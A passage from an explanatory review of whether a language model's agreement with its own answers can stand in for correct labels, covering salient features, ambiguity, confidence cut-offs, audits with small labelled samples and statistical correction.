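| Reward | One answer per problem | Majority of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 23.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Correct answers | 26.2 points | 9.9 points |

Training on agreement mostly brought single answers into line with the majority and did much less to make the majority right.

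Whether mistakes cancel also depends on what kind they are. Wilson and colleagues reversed some of a set of correct rewards and compared the direction of the resulting training step with the original, where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. Reversing 20% at random left the direction unchanged. Reversing the same share according to the length of the answer reduced the score to 0.29, and at about 31% the step pointed slightly away from the correct direction. A few wrongly accepted solutions may therefore do little harm in training if the model accepts them for unrelated reasons. But if it accepts every solution that adds the baker's new rolls to the ones she sold, those mistakes all push the same way, and training will strengthen them.

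## When the model agrees with itself about the wrong thing

If a model gives an item the same label under every prompt and example set, it is responding to some stable property of that item, but the agreement does not show which one. Suppose a model marks a maths solution true whenever it has at least three lines of working. Of 1,000 solutions, half are right, and 350 of the right ones and 200 of the wrong ones are that long. The model then labels 650 solutions correctly. Every label has an agreement rate of 1, so using that rate to separate the 350 wrong labels from the correct ones gives an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. A search for mutually predictable labels would not find the wrong labels either, because length predicts every label.

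*Position*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, calls most uncertainty scores for language models unsupervised clustering, because they measure whether a model's answers fit together, not whether the answers match the facts. That is a fair description of agreement rates, but they can still be useful, since right answers have varied less than wrong ones in many experiments. Those results may not carry over to a task where the model labels by a different property from the one the user wants.

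### A preference the model could not guess

Wen and colleagues built a task that their label search, ICM, was bound to fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems and filtered them so that exactly one poem in each pair mentioned the word "sun". That poem counted as the better one, as if the judge were someone who likes poems about the sun. The researchers told a 70-billion-parameter Llama model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than random guessing.

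Labels can be systematic even when their accuracy is at chance. A model that always chose the poem with more regular rhymes would be right about half the time if rhyme had nothing to do with the sun. Its labels could still be perfectly stable and consistent with one another.

The rule is simple, and a few pairs labelled by the person who likes sun poems might be enough to convey it. Without those pairs, the prompt contains no information about this preference, and comparing the model's answers with each other cannot supply it.

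### Features that compete with the truth

More often, the model could label by the right property, but another property is easier to pick up. Researchers call any property that a model picks up readily a salient feature, whether or not it is the one they want. In a study published in February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested how salient features affect labels. They used the base models Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which judged each item without writing out any reasoning.

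| Method | Source of the labels |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | The model's answer without examples |
| Random few-shot prompt | Its answer after examples with random labels |
| Bootstrapped prompt | Its answer after examples that it labelled in earlier rounds |
| Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) | A classifier on activations, trained to give opposite scores to "true" and "false" versions of an item |
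| Principal component analysis (PCA) | The direction in which the activations for those two versions differ most variably |
| Easy-to-hard | A classifier on activations, trained on correctly labelled statements about which number is larger |

They compared these methods with random classifiers, and with prompts and classifiers that used correct labels. They also used correct labels to choose which layer of the network to read and which end of an unsupervised classifier's scale meant "true". A user without correct labels couldn't make these choices this way, so the classifiers may perform somewhat worse in practice than they did here.

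The first test used GSM8K maths problems. The model saw one right and one wrong solution and had to pick the right one. The researchers then added a feature to one of the two, chosen at random.

| Added feature | Change in accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor is said to have given the same answer | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Within 5 points |
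| Past or future tense instead of present | Within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three features. The opinion is also reasonable to rely on, since a professor's answer to a school maths problem is usually right in ordinary text. In this dataset it was right only half the time, and a model without correct labels could not detect that.

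The second test used LIAR, a set of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual accuracy and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels followed leaning more closely than accuracy, as they should. With a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, the labels still followed leaning more closely for every method except some combinations of several PCA classifiers.

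Part of the reason may be that an 8B model lacks the facts to check a politician's claim about last year's budget, while the wording often reveals the speaker's politics. Even so, someone who wanted labels for factual accuracy would get labels for the speaker's politics instead.

The same thing happened with comments from news sites. When the task was to label whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. The prompts in both tests plainly named the property to label, so a clear instruction was not enough to make the model follow it.

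### When nearly every item has the same label

A user who does not know the correct labels also does not know how many of them are "true". Canavan and colleagues varied the share of right solutions in the GSM8K training set from 0% to 100%, then measured how well each method ranked right solutions above wrong ones.

CCS and PCA should fail at both extremes, because both first subtract the average activation of the "true" versions from each "true" version, and do the same for the "false" versions. If every solution in the training set is wrong, every "true" version is a false statement and every "false" version is a true one. Any difference that truth makes between the two versions is then the same for every item, so the subtraction should remove it along with the effect of the final word.

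With only right solutions, both methods became significantly worse. But with only wrong solutions, they did as well as on balanced data or better, which Canavan and colleagues found surprising. One possible explanation, which the experiment did not test, is that the model treats some wrong solutions as more plausible than others, which would leave differences for the classifier to detect even after the subtraction.

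Their more realistic test used 3,438 sequences of ten computer commands written by GPT-4o mini. Some sequences carried out an ordinary task, and others appeared to do so while downloading and running a dummy piece of malware. The methods were trained on data that was 50%, 99% or 100% safe, then tested on ranking safe sequences above malicious ones. At 99% and 100%, every method had an AUROC of 0.75 or less except easy-to-hard training, which does not use the skewed data. It reached 0.87 with the 70B model but only 0.67 with the 8B model, although CCS could reach 0.75 with the 8B model on balanced data.

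*3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a blog post about the study, reports that performance was already low on balanced data because of salient features such as length. The data also contained an accidental clue. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could have raised its AUROC by recognising the weaker model's style.

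Agreement is especially easy to misread when one class is rare. If 99% of sequences are safe and a model labels every sequence safe under every prompt, its agreement rate is 1 on every item and its accuracy is 99%, but it finds no malware.

Random example sets make this outcome more likely. At these proportions, 92% of random sets of eight examples contain only safe sequences (0.99⁸), and there is a 67% chance that five random sets contain no malicious ones at all (0.99⁴⁰). The model may then label everything safe partly because every example it has seen is safe. Balanced sets would avoid this, but someone has to find malicious examples first to build them.

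### Questions with no true answer

The third kind of data mixed maths solutions with value statements, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would score correct solutions very high for truth, incorrect ones very low, and value statements in between.

Canavan and colleagues measured this with relative confidence. Let G be the truth scores for maths and P those for the value statements, with means μ_G and μ_P. In an equal mixture of the two, the variance of all the scores is

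Var(X) = ½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²

and relative confidence is the share that comes from the spread of the maths scores:

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X)

Suppose a method scores every right maths solution 4 and every wrong one −4, with equal numbers of each. The mean is then 0 and the variance is 16. The table shows how the result depends on the scores for the value statements.

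| Scores for value statements | Relative confidence |
|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% |
| Half 2, half −2 | 80% |
| Half 4, half −4 | 50% |
| Half 8, half −8 | 20% |
| All 4 | 67% |

In the third row, the method is as confident about values as about arithmetic.

With Llama 3.1 70B, some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths items, but none of those that worked without correct labels for the task reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the maths and value items had the same mean score, a relative confidence of 60% would mean that the value scores were 82% as spread out as the maths scores.

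A low figure can also arise when a classifier separates topics, as the CCS classifier largely did with maths and politics, which increased the distance between the means. This is also a failure, but it differs from overconfidence about values and may result from this unusual mixture of texts. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of text differ more than is realistic.

Bootstrapping ranked maths solutions well, but it ended up marking all the politically liberal answers correct on questions that have no correct label. Over several rounds, a mild initial preference could have become a rule. Someone who saw only the final labels would find them consistent and confident.

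The model's activations did contain information that could have prevented this. A classifier performed well on them when the researchers trained it with correct labels for the maths and a target of 0.5 for the value statements.

### What this implies for agreement across example sets

Canavan and colleagues did not test agreement across example sets as a confidence score, so any implications of their results for agreement scores are inferences. They also left out fine-tuning, chat models and written reasoning, and used bootstrapping as a substitute for ICM that needs less compute.

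1. A salient feature such as political leaning can decide the label even when the prompt asks for something else.
2. The feature belongs to the item, so it stays the same when the examples change.
3. If it decides the label under each example set, the labels will agree, including those that are wrong.

This can almost certainly happen, but it is much less clear how often it does, because the study measured how well the labels matched the truth, not how often each label changed between example sets. A model might follow leaning under some sets and accuracy under others. Agreement would then be lowest on the statements where the two conflict, so low agreement would be a useful warning.

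Whether changing the examples reveals the problem probably depends on how strongly the feature influences the labels. In the maths test, the professor's opinion changed only a minority of answers. Those may have been the problems on which the model was least sure, so a new example set might have changed some of them back. On the political statements, the labels followed political leaning more closely overall, so there is less reason to expect new examples to reveal the problem.

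Examples that the model labelled itself will carry the same political pattern into every prompt. Correct labels from a person can break the pattern, but a small set of them often doesn't. Suppose a statement's accuracy is unrelated to its political leaning, and each label matches leaning half the time. Then one in 16 sets of four examples will fit a rule based on leaning alone, and almost a third will fit it on at least three examples. A person who suspects this problem can choose examples that include true and false statements from both sides.

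One can also change the suspected feature and see whether the label changes too. If the professor in the maths problems endorses the other answer and the model switches its label, it was relying on the endorsement. The same test works for length or punctuation. It is harder for political leaning, because reversing a statement's politics usually changes the facts it asserts. The test also only covers features that someone has thought of.

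### When two labels are defensible

Disagreement can also be misleading if an item has more than one acceptable label, like the sarcastic comment mentioned earlier. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about its answer. For the sarcastic comment, the uncertainty may be only about what "toxic" means.

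Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, show mathematically why a confidence score cannot separate the two. Let p* be the true distribution of answers and p the model's distribution. The total uncertainty, measured as the cross-entropy between them, has two parts:

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The first part is the entropy of the true distribution, which is zero if there is only one correct answer. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced earlier, which here measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. In this invented example, the true distribution is the share of readers who would call a comment toxic and the share who would call it harmless.

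| Readers: toxic/harmless | Model: toxic/harmless | Agreement rate | Distance from readers (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 60/40 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 60/40 | 60/40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 100/0 | 99/1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 60/40 | 99/1 | 0.99 | 1.70 |

The first two comments have the same agreement rate, but the model is far from the readers on one and matches them exactly on the other. The last two also share a rate, but the model almost matches the readers on one and has its largest gap from them in the table on the other. Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of the model's distribution alone can tell such cases apart.

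They also prove why agreement works when there is only one correct answer. If the model's answers are widely spread, no single answer can have a high probability, including the correct one. If they are concentrated, the model is probably close to the truth, provided its average error is small. Someone without an answer key has to assume that the average error is small.

They tested six open models and measured how well semantic entropy ranked questions by each model's distance from the truth, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy scored between 0.73 and 0.91 on TriviaQA, which they treated as having one answer per question. It scored between 0.57 and 0.67 on AmbigQA and between 0.52 and 0.59 on MAQA, two sets of questions with several valid answers.

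These results hold the model to a demanding standard, the true distribution of answers, which Tomov and colleagues estimated by counting how often each answer occurs with the topic in Wikipedia. When the question asks for one essential component of the fire triangle, their estimate is 35% heat, 36% fuel and 29% oxygen. A model that always answers "heat" is correct but far from that distribution. The near-chance figures therefore overstate the problem for someone who needs only one acceptable label per item.

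Cole and colleagues used a more forgiving test, counting an answer as correct if it was right under some reading of the question. They had the language model PaLM state an interpretation before answering, and they counted how many of ten samples matched its main answer. This count was the most reliable guide to when the model should decline to answer, especially on ambiguous questions. So agreement can still help to find acceptable answers to ambiguous questions, even if it reveals little about how the valid answers are distributed.

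### When the model settles on one reading

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) found that ambiguity can raise or lower confidence. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has one correct answer. The second accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third lacks a detail needed to answer it.

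They tested 16 scores on five models, including Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. Their measure, the prediction rejection ratio, is 0 if discarding the least confident answers works no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 if it removes wrong answers in the best possible order. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Score | One valid answer | Several valid answers | One valid answer, mixed with questions missing a detail |
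|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Token probability | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

When a question has several valid answers, the model's replies spread out and confidence is too low. If four answers are equally good and the model gives each equally often, the agreement rate is about 0.25 even though every reply is right. When a question is missing a detail, the model tends to pick one reading and repeat it, so confidence is too high. If asked how many rolls the baker has, without a time of day, a model might answer 16 every time because it always gives the count for the end of the story.

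The models almost never asked for clarification when a question was incomplete. Goloburda and colleagues counted any direct answer to such a question as wrong, which is strict, since nothing had prompted the models to ask. But measured uncertainty was lower for incomplete questions than for wrong answers to complete ones, regardless of how answers to the incomplete questions were graded.

A stable label may therefore reflect a convention the model applies. If a pupil reaches the right answer through wrong working, a model may mark the solution true under every prompt because it grades only the answer. That label is what the user wants if the teacher also grades only the answer, but it is wrong under every prompt if the teacher requires correct working.

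Detecting ambiguity from the answers is difficult. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) found that semantic entropy from Llama 3.1 8B distinguished ambiguous from unambiguous AmbigQA questions with an AUROC of only 0.54. Using activations instead raised the AUROC to as much as 0.73. Cole and colleagues (2023) also struggled, and their best method classified 58% of questions correctly in a set where 53% were ambiguous.

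Even an imperfect ambiguity signal can improve a confidence score. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained one classifier to predict ambiguity and fed its output to a second classifier that predicted errors. With Qwen3-14B and semantic entropy, the prediction rejection ratio rose from 0.42 to 0.51 on AmbigQA and from 0.64 to 0.76 on TriviaQA. The best gains were only about 0.02 and 0.03 when they had already combined six uncertainty scores.

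One example is the question of how many levels Pac-Man has. The answer can be 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops increasing. Semantic entropy alone led to a predicted error rate of 74%, and adding the ambiguity signal reduced it to almost zero. The method needs questions that people or another model have already labelled as ambiguous, so someone who has only unlabelled items can't use it.

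Disagreement between different models may be a better guide to ambiguity, at least when they all apply the same written rules. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took a labelling task from each of 14 political-science studies and drew 100 texts for each. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and three doctoral students labelled the texts using the same instructions. The models disagreed most on texts that also divided the students. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another.

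Readers can disagree about a text because it is difficult or because the labelling rules are unclear. Nakamura and colleagues tested the second explanation by rewriting a vague set of rules. Agreement rose among the students and between the students and the models, which suggests that unclear rules had caused some of the disagreement. The researchers recommend using disagreement between models to choose which texts a person should read, then clarifying the rules before labelling everything.

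A person who reads only the texts on which the models disagree will miss any ambiguity in the rules that all the models resolve in the same way. High agreement between models and students does not rule this out, because they may share assumptions that whoever wrote the rules did not intend.

### Combining predictors and adding easy tasks

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was an ensemble, which added up the scores of up to 256 classifiers, either random ones or successive PCA directions, in the hope that at least some would follow the truth. In the version without labels, each new classifier's scores are added if it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the items, and subtracted otherwise. This keeps the classifiers from cancelling each other out, but it also favors agreement with the property most of them already follow.

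The second remedy was to add an easy task with known answers, in this case the statements about which number is larger. One version trained a single classifier on both the CCS loss for the hard items and the correct labels for the easy ones. Another weighted each classifier in an ensemble in proportion to e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1), where AUROC is measured on the easy task. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.9 then gets about 20 times the weight of one with 0.6.

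Neither remedy was reliable. Ensembles of PCA classifiers no longer sorted the political statements mainly by leaning, but toxicity still dominated their labels for sexually explicit comments. PCA classifiers weighted by the easy task still ranked the maths solutions poorly when these were mixed with value statements. Another way of normalising the activations, which other researchers had proposed for salient features, made no appreciable difference when a professor endorsed one of the answers.

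Easy-to-hard training did best on the malicious commands, but only with the larger model. The method relies on the classifier finding a general direction for truth. A classifier that learned something specific to comparing numbers would also do well on the easy task, so you could not tell from its score there which of the two it had learned.

A few labels for the task itself are more direct evidence of what the user wants. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to predict how different groups of people would answer survey questions. After the first run, a person supplies the correct answers to the four questions with the lowest confidence, and the search runs again with those labels fixed. Accuracy improved substantially for the three groups with the worst results, with the largest gain, 33%, for Nigeria. The more accurate label sets were less coherent according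 to the model.

Other groups showed no significant change. Asking a person about only the least confident items also misses the model's confident mistakes. If a model confidently labels political statements by leaning, those statements will not be among the four that the person sees. The person should therefore also check some of the labels the model is most sure of.

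## Setting a threshold and checking it on a small labelled sample

The simplest way to use an agreement rate is to set a cut-off, keep the labels above it and send the other items to a person. A user can also keep every label and correct for the errors in a later analysis. Either way, the user needs some labels known to be correct to find out how many errors remain.

### How many errors a cut-off catches

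*Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (Pangakis, Wolken and Fasching, 2023) measured GPT-4's accuracy against the original human labels on 27 labelling tasks from social-science studies. GPT-4 labelled each text at least seven times with the same instructions, at a temperature of 0.6. It gave 85.1% of the texts the same label every time, and those labels were 19.4 percentage points more accurate than its labels for the other texts.

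The average accuracy across tasks was 85.5%. If that was also the accuracy across all texts, unanimous labels were right about 88% of the time and the others about 69%. Out of 1,000 texts, that gives:

| Labels | Texts | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 851 | about 99 |
| Not unanimous | 149 | about 46 |

Correctly relabelling all 149 doubtful texts by hand would raise accuracy to about 90% but leave two thirds of the errors. Results also varied by task. In nine of the 27 tasks, GPT-4 either missed more than half of the texts it should have found or was wrong on more than half of those it picked out.

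Using more than one model can help find errors. Farr and colleagues took the gap between the two highest log-probabilities from each of three models, then added up the gaps of the models that chose the same label. When Flan UL2 labelled the stance of tweets, the 20% with the lowest combined scores contained about half of its errors. Flan UL2 mislabelled 24% of all the tweets, so about six in ten labels in that lowest-scoring 20% were wrong. But on political ideology, the combined score did worse than the single-model gap for two of the three models.

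Some items below a cut-off are ambiguous, so one person's label may not settle them. In studies where human coding was relatively reliable, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that models agreed with a human coder about 89% of the time on clear texts and 66% on texts the coders disagreed about.

Removing doubtful labels may matter less if the labels are only used to train a classifier. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) used repeated answers to identify noisy labels and found minimal differences between classifiers trained with and without those labels.

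### Choosing the cut-off

A confidence cut-off of 0.9 does not limit errors to 10%. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) tested fixed cut-offs on GPT-4o's stated confidence. The table gives the share of labels above each cut-off and the share of those that were wrong.

| Task | Wrong without a cut-off | Confidence above 90%: kept, wrong | Confidence above 95%: kept, wrong |
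|---|---|---|---|
| Stance on global warming | 25% | 63%, 16% | 25%, 3% |
| Misinformation | 19% | 50%, 14% | 3%, 4% |
| Political bias of articles | 38% | 18%, 17% | 8%, 13% |

The stricter cut-off gave more accurate labels but kept far fewer of them. The right balance differed by task, so finding it requires a labelled sample.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) developed a way to choose the cut-off and used it with agreement across example sets. A model picks the better of two responses using up to five example sets, and the score is the average probability of the winning label across those sets. They set the cut-off in four steps.

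1. Have people label a random sample, usually of 500 items.
2. Start with the strictest cut-off and count the model's errors among the sample items above it.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, which allows for luck in the sample.
4. Lower the cut-off step by step and stop at the last one whose bound is within the target.

In this invented example, the target is an error rate of at most 10%, with 90% confidence.

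| Cut-off | Sample labels kept | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 250 | 10 | 4.0% | 6.1% |
| 0.9 | 330 | 23 | 7.0% | 9.1% |
| 0.8 | 400 | 38 | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The user should choose 0.9. The observed error rate at 0.8 is also below 10%, but the true rate could easily be higher.

Jung and colleagues tested this on pairs of summaries, aiming for 90% agreement with people. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data.

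| Method | Labels kept | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, fixed cut-off of 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, lowest cut-off with an observed error rate under 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three models, cut-offs chosen with the upper bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The last method starts with a cheap model and passes an item to a stronger one only if the score is too low. On chatbot conversations, with a target of 85% agreement, it kept 63.2% of labels and reached 85.8%. GPT-4 reached 78.5% when it judged every item.

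Most of this reliability came from testing the cut-off. With only one example set, and so no agreement across sets to measure, the method still kept 60.9% of the chatbot labels and met the target equally often. Using five sets kept only 2.3 percentage points more and cost over four times as much. A trained confidence score may do better still. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) reports that one met such targets more often than agreement across example sets did.

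### Auditing the unanimous labels

A user who has already chosen a cut-off can check it with a smaller sample. If the cut-off is unanimity, the user can pick 100 unanimous labels at random and have a person label those items without seeing the model's answers. If a share p of all the unanimous labels is wrong, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 2.95%. Finding no errors therefore gives 95% confidence that the error rate among unanimous labels is below about 3%.

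| Errors found in 100 labels | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 1 | 4.7% |
| 3 | 7.6% |
| 12 | 18.7% |

In the earlier example where unanimous labels were right 87.5% of the time, the audit would find about 12 errors. The chance of finding none would be less than one in half a million.

Checking only doubtful labels would not reveal this problem. That example had about 800 unanimous labels and 200 doubtful ones, with about 100 errors in each group, so checking every doubtful label would still miss about half the errors. Checking 100 labels from each group would find about 12 errors among the unanimous labels and 50 among the doubtful ones. Weighting these rates by group size gives an overall error rate of 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 50% = 19.6%, close to the true 20%. The doubtful sample also shows whether the cut-off is discarding too many good labels.

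An audit can miss a serious failure if one class is rare. Take the earlier case of a model that labels every command sequence safe when 1% contain malware. Its error rate really is below 3%, but it misses all the malware. A random sample of 100 sequences has a 37% chance of containing no malware, and a sample needs about 300 to have a 95% chance of including any. The user should decide beforehand which errors matter and make the sample large enough to find them.

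A low average error rate can also hide a group of items on which the model is confidently wrong. A user who suspects that long solutions are such a group needs a separate labelled sample of them.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends reading the cases where the model's label differs from the person's, since the person may have made the mistake or the instructions may be unclear. If the user then changes the prompt or the cut-off, they need a fresh sample to check the new version.

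### Using the labels in a later analysis

Researchers often label texts to compare groups, and even a small error rate can distort the comparison. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) explains that estimates are unbiased only if the model's errors average zero for every combination of the variables studied. If a model wrongly accepts long solutions, and pupils at one school write longer ones, that school will seem better at maths, even if every label is unanimous.

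In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models label texts for 37 social-science tasks and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They compared each result with the one from human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about half the time. These figures average the rate of false positives with the rate of missed or reversed effects. Accurate labels reduced the risk, but one task still had a 16% risk with an F1 score of 96%.

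A random check makes it possible to correct an estimate. Let ŷᵢ be the model's label for item i (1 for true, 0 for false), yᵢ the person's label, and πᵢ the probability of selecting the item for checking. Let cᵢ be 1 if the person checked it and 0 otherwise. The corrected share of true items is

(1/n) Σᵢ [ŷᵢ + (cᵢ / πᵢ)(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)]

Suppose a model marks 600 of 1,000 solutions as true, and a person checks a tenth of the unanimous labels and half of the doubtful ones.

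| Labels | Wrongly marked true | Wrongly marked false | Each error stands for | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 8 | 2 | 10 | −60 |
| Doubtful | 30 | 20 | 2 | −20 |

The corrected total is 520. If the unanimous labels could not be sampled, the estimate would be 580, because the sample would contain none of their errors.

*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) uses the model's confidence to decide which items people should label, then combines the human and model labels in the estimate. On three tasks, this reduced the number of human labels needed by over 25%.

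Baumann and colleagues tested this method too. With as few as 100 human labels, it limited false positives to the intended 5%. But such corrections missed real effects more often than mixing human and model labels did, by up to 60 percentage points. Choosing items by confidence instead of at random made little difference. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

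### Judging a whole run without correct labels

In *Evaluating LLMs Without Oracle Feedback*, Chen, Yin and Tsang (2025) tried to judge a whole labelling run from its consistency. A small text-encoding model acts as a second labeller. For each possible label, it finds the five examples with that label that are most similar to the text, then picks the label whose examples are closest on average. The language model labels the text twice, once alone and once with the second labeller's choice in the prompt. A text is consistent if all three labels match. The run's score is the number of consistent texts divided by the number of inconsistent ones, so a run with 80% consistent texts scores 4.

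Across ten datasets, the correlation between the ratio and accuracy was 0.93 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4o mini, 0.81 for Llama 8B and 0.72 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

These correlations suggest that a low ratio is a reason to examine a task more closely, but they are much weaker evidence about the exact accuracy on a new task. Gemini's accuracy ranged from 29% to 87%, so a score that only separated easy datasets from hard ones would correlate well with it. A correlation of 0.72 also leaves about half of the variation in accuracy unexplained. To convert a ratio into an accuracy, the user would need similar datasets with known accuracy and would have to assume the new task follows the same pattern.

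The ratio was less useful for choosing a model. It favoured Gemini on all ten datasets, so always choosing Gemini without calculating it would have given the same result. Gemini was the most accurate model on six of the datasets, and on one of the others it was 7.8 percentage points less accurate than the best model.

The method also needs human labels, because the second labeller requires labelled examples equal to 5% of the data. For 10,000 texts, that is 500 labels, enough to estimate the language model's accuracy directly to within about four percentage points.

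*CancerGUIDE* (2025) found that self-consistency also correlated with accuracy when models applied cancer-treatment guidelines. It recommends consistency checks for fields where this correlation holds, but confirming that it holds in a new field requires correct labels.

### Learning to score a single answer

An agreement rate normally requires several answers per item. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) collect repeated answers in advance, then use them to score single answers.

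1. Have the model answer a few hundred unlabelled questions at least twice and record whether the answers match.
2. Give the first answer to each question a score that needs no repeats. This can be its token probability, or the output of a classifier trained to predict from the model's activations whether another answer would match.
3. Fit a step function that converts this score into the share of matching answers. If the score came from a trained classifier, use questions that were not part of its training.
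4. For a new question, get one answer, calculate its score and convert it into a confidence.

One pair of answers either matches or doesn't, so an agreement rate has to be calculated from many pairs. If 200 answers have a token probability near 0.9 and the second answer matches the first in 140 cases, later answers with that token probability get a confidence of 0.7.

The researchers tested nine reasoning models on maths and factual questions, in 36 combinations of model and dataset. The table gives averages.

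| Confidence score | Answers per new question | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 1 | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Token probability, converted | 1 | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| Trained classifier, converted | 1 | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| Agreement among 100 answers | 100 | 0.090 | 0.836 |
| Same method trained on correct labels | 1 | 0.051 | 0.732 |

The single-answer scores were as well calibrated as agreement among 100 answers, but much worse at ranking answers. Using activations from a separate open model instead of the model's own gave almost the same results, so the method also works with closed models. Calibration was worse when the new questions came from a different dataset or language.

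The method inherits the main weakness of agreement. Let C be the confidence, S the probability that another answer would match, and Z be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Then

|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|

The left side is the calibration error at confidence C. Adding unlabelled questions reduces the first term on the right, which measures how well the score predicts matching answers, but not the second, which is the gap between matching and being correct. If a model repeats its answer 90% of the time on some kind of question but is right only half the time, the method will learn a confidence near 0.9 for those questions.

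### When people cannot judge the labels

An audit needs someone who can recognise a wrong label. If nobody can, for instance because a proof is too long or too advanced to check, unanimous labels that are 87.5% accurate look the same as ones that are 99% accurate. A failure may go unnoticed for as long as people use the labels.

One substitute is to plant items with known answers among the real ones and check the model's labels for them. If it labels 100 planted items correctly, the 3% limit applies to items like those. But items with known answers are usually ones that someone could work out, so they are likely to be easier than the real ones. A model that mislabels 1% of checkable proofs and 20% of the others would have a 37% chance of labelling all 100 planted, checkable proofs correctly.

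The model may also have seen the answers to published items in training. A user can make new items by inserting an error into a correct proof, which guarantees that the right label is "false" no matter how hard the proof is. But inserted errors are often simpler than the ones people make, and a model that notices a changed number may still miss a subtle false assumption.

It helps to plant items of varying difficulty. If the model's error rate rises from 1% on easy items to 4% and then 9% on harder ones, it is probably above 9% on items that nobody can check, but the planted items cannot show how far above.
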